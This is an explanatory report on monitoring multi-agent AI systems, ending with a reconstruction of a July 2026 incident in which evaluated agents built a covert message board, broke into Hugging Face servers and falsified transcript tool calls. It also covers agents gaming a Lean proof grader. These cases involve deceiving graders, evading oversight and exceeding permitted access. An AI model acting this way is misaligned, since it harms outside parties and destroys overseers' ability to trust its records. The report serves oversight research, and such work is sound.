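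Their remedy lets a subagent pause at any point and send the orchestrator its status, a request for a change and the tool results that support the request. Across three benchmarks, this raised task success by an average of 9.1% relative to the best alternative. But a subagent pauses only for a problem it recognises. Agent A has no reason to pause, because a failed backup with a retry in the queue doesn't stop it from doing its job.

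The orchestrator can also lose information it has received. *DynaFlow* (2026) describes failures on a set of difficult science questions in which the final answer dropped or overrode a correct intermediate result. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on the same questions in which at least one agent was right in 95.5% of cases, but the orchestrated answer was right in only 87.4%.

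Overseers also can't rely on the orchestrator to catch its own mistakes. *SemaClaw* (2026) warns that the orchestrator's errors reach all the agents below it before anyone can detect them. If the orchestrator never asks about backups, its record won't show that it should have.

### Shared stores and gateways

Anthropic's Fermat run of November 2026 is a large example of a team whose traffic passes through a few shared points. According to Martin, each of the 1,000 agents worked in its own sandbox without internet access and could reach the outside only through a gateway. The gateway carried the agents' calls to the model and their requests to a shared code repository and a shared database, which they used to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it could run, and a second monitor later reviewed everything the team had done.

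Some oversight of such a team takes very little work. One query to the database can show whether two agents have claimed the same task, and a counter at the gateway can enforce a limit on requests. The gateway can also refuse a request before it takes effect.

A gateway monitor may lack the context to interpret a request. For example, a command to delete a table looks the same whether or not the table has a backup. Because all the model calls in the Fermat run went through the gateway, a complete recording at the gateway would include everything the models read and wrote, but someone would still have to read it. A monitor on the database alone would miss whatever an agent worked out in its own sandbox and never wrote down.

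The team completed its proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing the work, so these restrictions did not prevent 1,000 agents from completing a difficult task. But the proof does not measure how well the monitors work, because a team can finish its task whether or not its monitors would have caught a problem.

### A pooled monitor

A pooled monitor can find a dangerous combination that no agent has reported or written to a shared store, but it needs access to every record. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has this access only if it governs every agent in the system. If the calendar agent belonged to a supplier, the overseer might be unable to read its log and would have to negotiate with the supplier to learn the release time.

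A monitor with access to every record can still fail to interpret them. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in five applications with three to five agents each. The faults included slow tools, altered tool results and tasks sent to the wrong agent. The researchers then gave language models the joined trace of each run, without labels, and asked them to identify the fault. The best model picked the correct fault type out of ten in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing. No model got both the type and the location right in more than 22% of cases.

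The models did especially badly when a safety check wrongly let a request through. The trace recorded a pass, so a reader had to know the policy to see that the check should have blocked the request. Giving the models a fault-free run of the same task for comparison helped a great deal with some other faults but did not solve this one. The models worked from shortened traces and had no worked examples, so a monitor built for a particular system might do better.

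### Reports from peers

Agents that use each other's work may notice problems that nobody told a monitor to look for. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment Google DeepMind published in September 2026. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The agents could use a public board, direct messages and a shared library, to which the software added every proof that passed an automatic grader.

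In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent discovered that the grader allowed it to redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made the statement trivial to prove without changing its text. Other agents found the fake proofs in the library and copied the method, and within 28 minutes the team had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

By the end, 14% of the agents had cheated and 24% had objected, while 62% had never noticed. One agent used a test file to confirm the flaw, refused to exploit it, warned the others on the board and filed a bug report that named the method. Some agents had therefore detected the problem in time, but their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run, so the overseers learned of it only afterwards.

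Asking the agents directly might have worked. A random sample of ten agents at the end of the run had a 94% chance of including at least one that had objected. The overseer would have had to take a single complaint seriously, because most agents would have reported nothing wrong. That would have been easy with the bug report, since anyone could test its claim by running one file.

A simple count of solved problems at the grader would also have given a warning. The team solved about 0.65 problems a minute before the cheating began and 1.2 a minute afterwards, even though the remaining problems were those it had failed to solve in the first hour. Closing the library would have slowed the spread of the cheat, but the researchers point out that the agents that objected had discovered the cheating through the same open channels.

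Agents can't report what none of them knows, such as the danger to the table in the release example. They may also share a fault, especially if they are copies of one model. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that when one copy starts to misbehave in a particular situation, others are likely to follow, and so recommends using a different model to monitor the agents, ideally one from a different family.

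### Keeping the state in one readable place

The overseer can change the system so that fewer facts are spread out, instead of adding monitors. As Gosmar and colleagues note, *n* agents can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and in each pair one agent may be waiting for another whose state it can't see. That makes 1,225 pairs for 50 agents and almost 500,000 for 1,000. If all 1,000 agents keep their state in one store, the overseer can read it there.

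This can also help the agents. In Anthropic's earlier work on Fermat's Last Theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state. Martin reports that the team solved this with a platform that recorded which smaller statements each statement depended on and which of those still needed a proof. For the 1,000-agent run, an ordinary database was enough.

The release team could keep one record per release, listing the release time, the tables the release will delete, and each table's latest backup and test restoration result. The backup software and the calendar should write their own entries, so that the record doesn't depend on A or C remembering to report anything. A simple query can then find every table due for deletion without a tested backup, as long as the tools send in their entries.

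The drawback is that someone has to choose the fields in advance, and any fact without a field stays scattered. A store that everybody trusts can also spread errors to everybody, as DeepMind's library did with the fake proofs. Each entry should therefore show who or what wrote it. Agents must also be unable to bypass the record, and a gateway is a good way to enforce this.

The state has to be in one place, but the work can be spread across machines. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

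### Planting events to test the monitors

A quiet monitor may mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitor doesn't work. To distinguish the two, the overseer can plant harmless events and count how many the monitor finds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives the reasons for planting communication faults instead of waiting for them: many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study in a live system. The same reasons apply to events whose evidence is split among agents, and a test of these could work as follows:

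1. Build the event in a copy of the system that has no access to real data. In the release example, the table would contain only invented records.
2. Prepare versions with the evidence split among different numbers of agents. For two agents, A knows about the failed backup and the release time, and B knows about the deletion. For three, use the original split. For four, B knows only that its script runs "cleanup 7", and a new agent, D, knows that cleanup 7 deletes the table. Check that the danger can't be established if any one piece is missing.
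3. Introduce the facts through the agents' ordinary tools. Zhang and colleagues put software between agents and their tools to create the faults, recorded each fault in a separate file and removed any marker that would give it away.
4. Check that every event took place and left evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added 15 seconds to messages between agents, the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the agents' own working time varied. A monitor can hardly be blamed for missing a delay that left no trace.
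5. Add a harmless twin of each event that differs in one fact, such as a successful backup, and count the false alarms.
6. Run the events at times that the people watching the monitors can't predict. For each number of agents, record the share of events detected, the share detected before the deadline and the delay since the last piece of evidence appeared.

The overseer should also test how often the monitor detects a single relevant fact. If it detects 80% of them and its misses are independent, it should detect all the facts in 64% of events split between two agents, 51% of those split among three and 33% of those split among five. If it catches only 20% of the three-agent events, it is probably detecting the facts but failing to combine them, so a better summary of each log would not help much.

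A small test can make a monitor look better than it is. A monitor that detects all 20 planted events could still have a miss rate of up to about 14%, since a monitor with that miss rate would detect all 20 about one time in twenty.

A monitor's delay matters as much as its detection rate. If C decides at 17:10 to move the release forward to 17:55, a monitor that reads the logs every hour on the hour won't detect the change until 18:00, after the release. Errors can also spread while the monitor waits. Chen and colleagues planted hidden errors near the start of a chain of calculations. On average, each error corrupted 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage one. Retrying did not repair most of these errors and only delayed their detection. The chain was built so that each stage needed the one before it, so other systems may spread errors less.

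The overseer should run planted-event tests on a system that already works properly without planted events. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents for an early-stage auditing system. Across 220 runs, their monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the effect of the errors. A separate monitor that checked those connections found one such defect in every run. A first planted-event test may therefore produce a list of defects to repair before repeating the test.

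### Estimating what nobody found

Planted events cover only the dangers the tester thought of. To estimate how many real events went unseen, the overseer can use capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two detectors search the same logs. After someone has checked every finding, the first has found 40 real events and the second 30, with 20 in common. The second detector found 20 of the first one's 40 events, so it seems to find about half of all events. If the 30 it found are half of the total, there are 60:

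estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the detectors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different events, which leaves about 10 that neither found. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 15 events in common instead of 20, the estimated total would be 80, with 25 events unseen.

The calculation assumes that the second detector is equally likely to find an event whether or not the first one found it. Detectors with similar weaknesses break this assumption, because both find the easy events and miss the hard ones. Their large overlap makes each seem more thorough than it is, so the estimate is too low.

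For example, suppose there are 50 easy events and 50 hard ones, and each of two detectors finds 80% of the easy events and 20% of the hard ones. Each detector finds 50 events, and about 34 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74, instead of 100. Together the detectors have found 66 different events, so the overseer would expect them to have missed about 8, when they have missed 34.

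In the extreme case, neither detector can find a certain kind of event. Suppose the 60 events in the first calculation are all of kinds that the detectors can find, but there are another 60 that each involve two agents, and neither detector can find these because both judge each log separately. The detectors still find 40 and 30 events with 20 in common, so the estimated total is still 60. That implies 10 unseen events, when there are actually 70.

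The overseer can reduce this error by using detectors that work differently, such as models from different families, or a pooled reader of the agents' text paired with a set of rules at the gateway. Planted events can show whether the detectors differ enough. If each detector misses 30% of the planted events and the misses are unrelated, both should miss about 9% of them. If both miss the same 25%, they share a weakness, and the overseer should treat the capture–recapture estimate as a minimum. Detectors that specialise in different events cause the opposite error, since their small overlap makes the estimate too high.

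Comparing two detectors cannot reveal incidents in records that neither received. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

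Even if two detectors had agreed on all of the original 141,000 transcripts, they would have missed the fourth incident, because its transcript was not among them. An overseer can find missing transcripts only by checking the set against an independent source.

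## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: signals missed and events reconstructed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until July 20, nine days after the break-in, although several groups of its staff had seen warning signs since May.

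### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

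Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Late on July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a store of software packages that all the agents could reach. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

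The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The false belief spread through the board, much as belief in the missing contact list had spread in the AI Village, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader.

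Some of the agents hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would show how the grader worked. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early on July 11, agents extracted confidential data from one of the company's servers, and about twelve hours later they were running their own commands there. By July 13, when Hugging Face locked them out, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

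### Who at OpenAI knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report describes five occasions on which staff learned something relevant.

| Date | Who | What they learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Agents were still using the board a month later |
| June 27 | On-call responders | An ExploitGym run was using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network | They advised that there was no need to stop the run |
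| July 5 | Responders to an outage | Unauthorised users had administrator control of the package store | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Staff in contact with Hugging Face | Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion | They asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Responders to a security alert | Someone was using the package store's credentials in unusual ways | They traced this to ExploitGym, began stopping the runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

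By July 5, OpenAI's staff had collectively seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet and take over a shared service. Anyone who knew all of this would have had a good reason to keep the tests off. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or its significance. Their teams repaired the flaw they had found, removed the shared credentials and rebuilt the store, which incidentally cleared the board. The agents had a new board the day after testing resumed.

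Divided knowledge explains the decision of June 27 much less well. That day, one group of responders knew which test was running, that its agents were using a message board and that the agents were probing the network. They knew enough to see that the isolation had failed. They may have had no rule requiring them to stop a run in such a case, or they may have thought the behaviour harmless in a test of hacking skills.

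OpenAI observes that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. The category can matter because a team that treats an event as a software flaw will repair the flaw but may not address the agents' cooperation. The company says some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that it is still reviewing how it handled them.

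OpenAI is the only source for this timeline of what its staff knew. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But Wijk and colleagues could not check who had received which warning, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

### Would a monitor have caught it?

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

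A monitor could plausibly have raised the alarm in time. OpenAI dates the first confirmed post after the rebuild to 16:01 UTC on July 8, and the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on July 11, about 60 hours later. Even if the monitor had taken a day and a half after that post, its alarm would have come about a day before the leak.

The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. When one found the board, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". If its misses were independent, even a monitor that recognised only one in ten such agents would have had a better than 99% chance of flagging at least one of the first 53.

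OpenAI tested its monitors on records of an incident it had already studied. For its retrospective reviews, it used what it had learned to improve the monitors' recall, the share of relevant cases they find. A monitor adjusted to find a known event will probably find it, so that result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar event.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. If 20,000 agents were running and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, responders would have 200 false alarms to check. At 15 minutes each, that would take 50 hours of work, and the real alarm might be near the end of the queue.

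A timely alarm would not have been enough by itself. On June 27, an alert reached people who correctly identified the message board, but they let the run continue. The retrospective test is good evidence that the agents' reasoning contained the warning signs, but it can't show that the person who received the page in July would have stopped the run.

### Putting the agents' activity back together

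Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They interviewed nine researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to read the records.

The investigators started with the messages. The part of the package store that served as the main board held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million followed the agents' message format. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that these were not deliberate communication, although most seemed related to cheating.

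Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, because agents had to cut a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Software grouped the pieces by their labels and numbering, put them in order and tried to decode the result. This reduced more than a million entries to 5,855 files, of which 4,489 could be decoded. The investigators estimated that there were about 63,000 other messages, but the categories in their breakdown add up to about 70,700, so the total is approximate.

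The investigators could learn little from a message such as "has anyone tried this?" without knowing what its writer was working on, so they also needed transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When OpenAI later repeated one of the investigators' tests on a larger sample, it found that this first set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent whose record mentioned the main board. Some were already in the first set, so the two sets together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

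From the fuller set, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They had taken it for a stage of some joint project. They did not discover until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts.

Next, they matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. A model went through each transcript in sections as long as its context window. From each section, it picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. Software then paired the written messages with the read ones. This produced a database of about 110,000 messages with their surrounding context. The database held more messages than the board did, partly because it included duplicates and messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

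These links worked much like the links between spans in a trace. They showed that the agent PHASEONE had sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that came from PHASEONE, directly or through other agents. Someone reading only one of those nine agents' transcripts would have seen an agent taking a request from a peer, with no sign of how many others were working for the same coordinator.

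The transcripts recorded when each run began and ended, but not when each action took place. To estimate the missing times, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, the method puts step 105 at 14:02:30.

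They tested this by hiding known times and estimating them from the times on either side. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy in long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

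Such timing errors hardly matter for a chart of hourly activity, but they can reverse the order of two discoveries made a minute apart. One case of falsification appeared to come before the board existed, which the investigators think is a mistake. Where one agent read another's message, the message must have been written first, so investigators can use this happened-before relation to check the order without relying on a clock.

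### What a sample of 100 messages can support

The database could not show which transcripts were missing, because the investigators had built it from the transcripts they had. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board for July 7–13, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
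|---|---|
| Found the writer and the action | 93 |
| Found the writer but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Most of the six messages had a simple explanation. Either the agent's transcript had ended before it wrote the message, or its machine had been reset, which erased part of the record. The investigators' list of explanations adds up to seven, probably because one message appears twice.

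Wijk and colleagues conclude from the 99 messages with a known writer that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. If the true figure were exactly 95%, a sample of 100 would include five messages by outsiders on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be only 3.7%. If the true figure were 97%, that chance would be 19%. It is therefore unlikely that outsiders wrote 5% of the messages, but quite possible that they wrote 3%, or about 1,900 of the 63,000. "Well over 95%" is a reasonable best estimate, but the sample alone can't establish it.

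The investigators also concluded from the 93 messages with a known action that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The 95% confidence interval is 86% to 97%, and narrowing it to one percentage point either side would take a sample of about 2,500 messages. Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which is consistent with this result.

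A sample of this size can easily miss something small and important. If agents outside the set had written 300 messages to plan a separate attack, there would be a 62% chance that the sample included none of them.

The sample also came only from the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents exchanged through the package store, but agents also shared files through outside services. An agent that read the board without posting could not appear in the sample. OpenAI's search for transcripts that mentioned the board was a better way to find such agents.

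### Altered records and unreliable readers

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but more skilful alterations might leave no trace. Their search also missed some known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board, so the true share is probably higher.

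OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Either the monitors read a different record, or OpenAI had not observed these cases. The agents said in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive the automatic grader. The investigators found no sign that the agents tried to falsify the reasoning itself, so they could also look for the alterations there.

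The board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied its contents on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the package store. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and saw no attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from July 19.

The larger problem was reading all 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. If they averaged three million tokens, one person would need nearly a century of full-time work to read them. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed their own trees of subagents. The agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but had to rely on the agents' judgement for much of the rest.

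The AI readers made several mistakes that the investigators noticed only later. One left out a large amount of data from a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. Follow-up work found them and led to a separate search for tampering. A search for one kind of behaviour can therefore miss a closely related kind.

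GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. As a reader of transcripts, it often adopted the agent's point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first reader had been too harsh.

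Two readers with the same bias can agree and both be wrong. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had lied. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, although no one could have read this much in six days.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages and the dates of the main events rest on records that simple software can count, and OpenAI's account broadly agrees with them. Some details still differ. OpenAI counts 14 usable Hugging Face credentials in the discovery of July 10, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Findings about the agents' motives depend much more on which passages the AI readers chose, so they should carry less weight.

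The same caution applies to what the readers did not find. In one search for agents that tried to warn a human, they found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that tried. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and a few objected on the board, but their objections reached only other agents.

### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on which seven questions to ask about the agents' behaviour. The investigation therefore did not cover the first message boards in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. They had to request data from OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information from their report.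 They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

Critics objected to these terms in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite the same people again. Another thought the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that agents had begun to cooperate before the period they could study. A reply pointed out that the agreed scope excluded root causes, as the report states. This disclosure answers the charge of concealment but not the objection that the scope was too narrow.

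Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some of the pressure. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They also praise OpenAI for answering their questions and supplying more data when they found gaps. Without that data, they would have had to rely on the first 285 transcripts.

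The terms limited the investigators' questions more than they weakened the answers. The investigators could test whether they had most of the transcripts, and they published the result, but they could not examine why the warnings of May and June had so little effect, which is the question that matters most for oversight. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. Such a body would not need the company's consent to investigate its decisions.

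### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced changes aimed at most of the weaknesses the incident exposed. Some were in force in August 2026, and others were still in development.

| Weakness | Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors were not reading these evaluations | Reasoning monitors are mandatory for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | In force |
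| Responders could let a run continue despite a serious warning | After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In force |
| It was unclear who should deal with misbehaving agents | A protocol sets out when to escalate, which teams to involve, and who can stop or restart a run | In development |
| Stopping the runs took hours | Tools halt every run of a given type, and runs end automatically if nobody answers a page | In development |

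Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI is watching more closely which tools its agents use and what they do with them. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Ruling out a false alarm is allotted another 30 minutes, so a severe case should lead to a pause about an hour after detection. On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first attempts to stop the runs.

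The 30-minute rule also changes what responders have to prove. On June 27, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the activity unless someone can show that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was not false, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI's planned escalation criteria include unauthorised coordination between agents, but a pause would still depend on how severe a message board was considered to be.

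The new monitors may be less effective against more discreet agents. One LessWrong commenter expected reasoning monitors to catch an incident like this one, because the agents announced their discoveries plainly, but worried that future agents might divide the suspicious steps among themselves so that no single transcript looked alarming. OpenAI says its monitors examine sequences of activity as well as reasoning, but it has published no results for events whose evidence is split among several agents. It is also adding tripwires and automated probes to test its controls regularly, and could use similar tests to measure how often its monitors detect such events.
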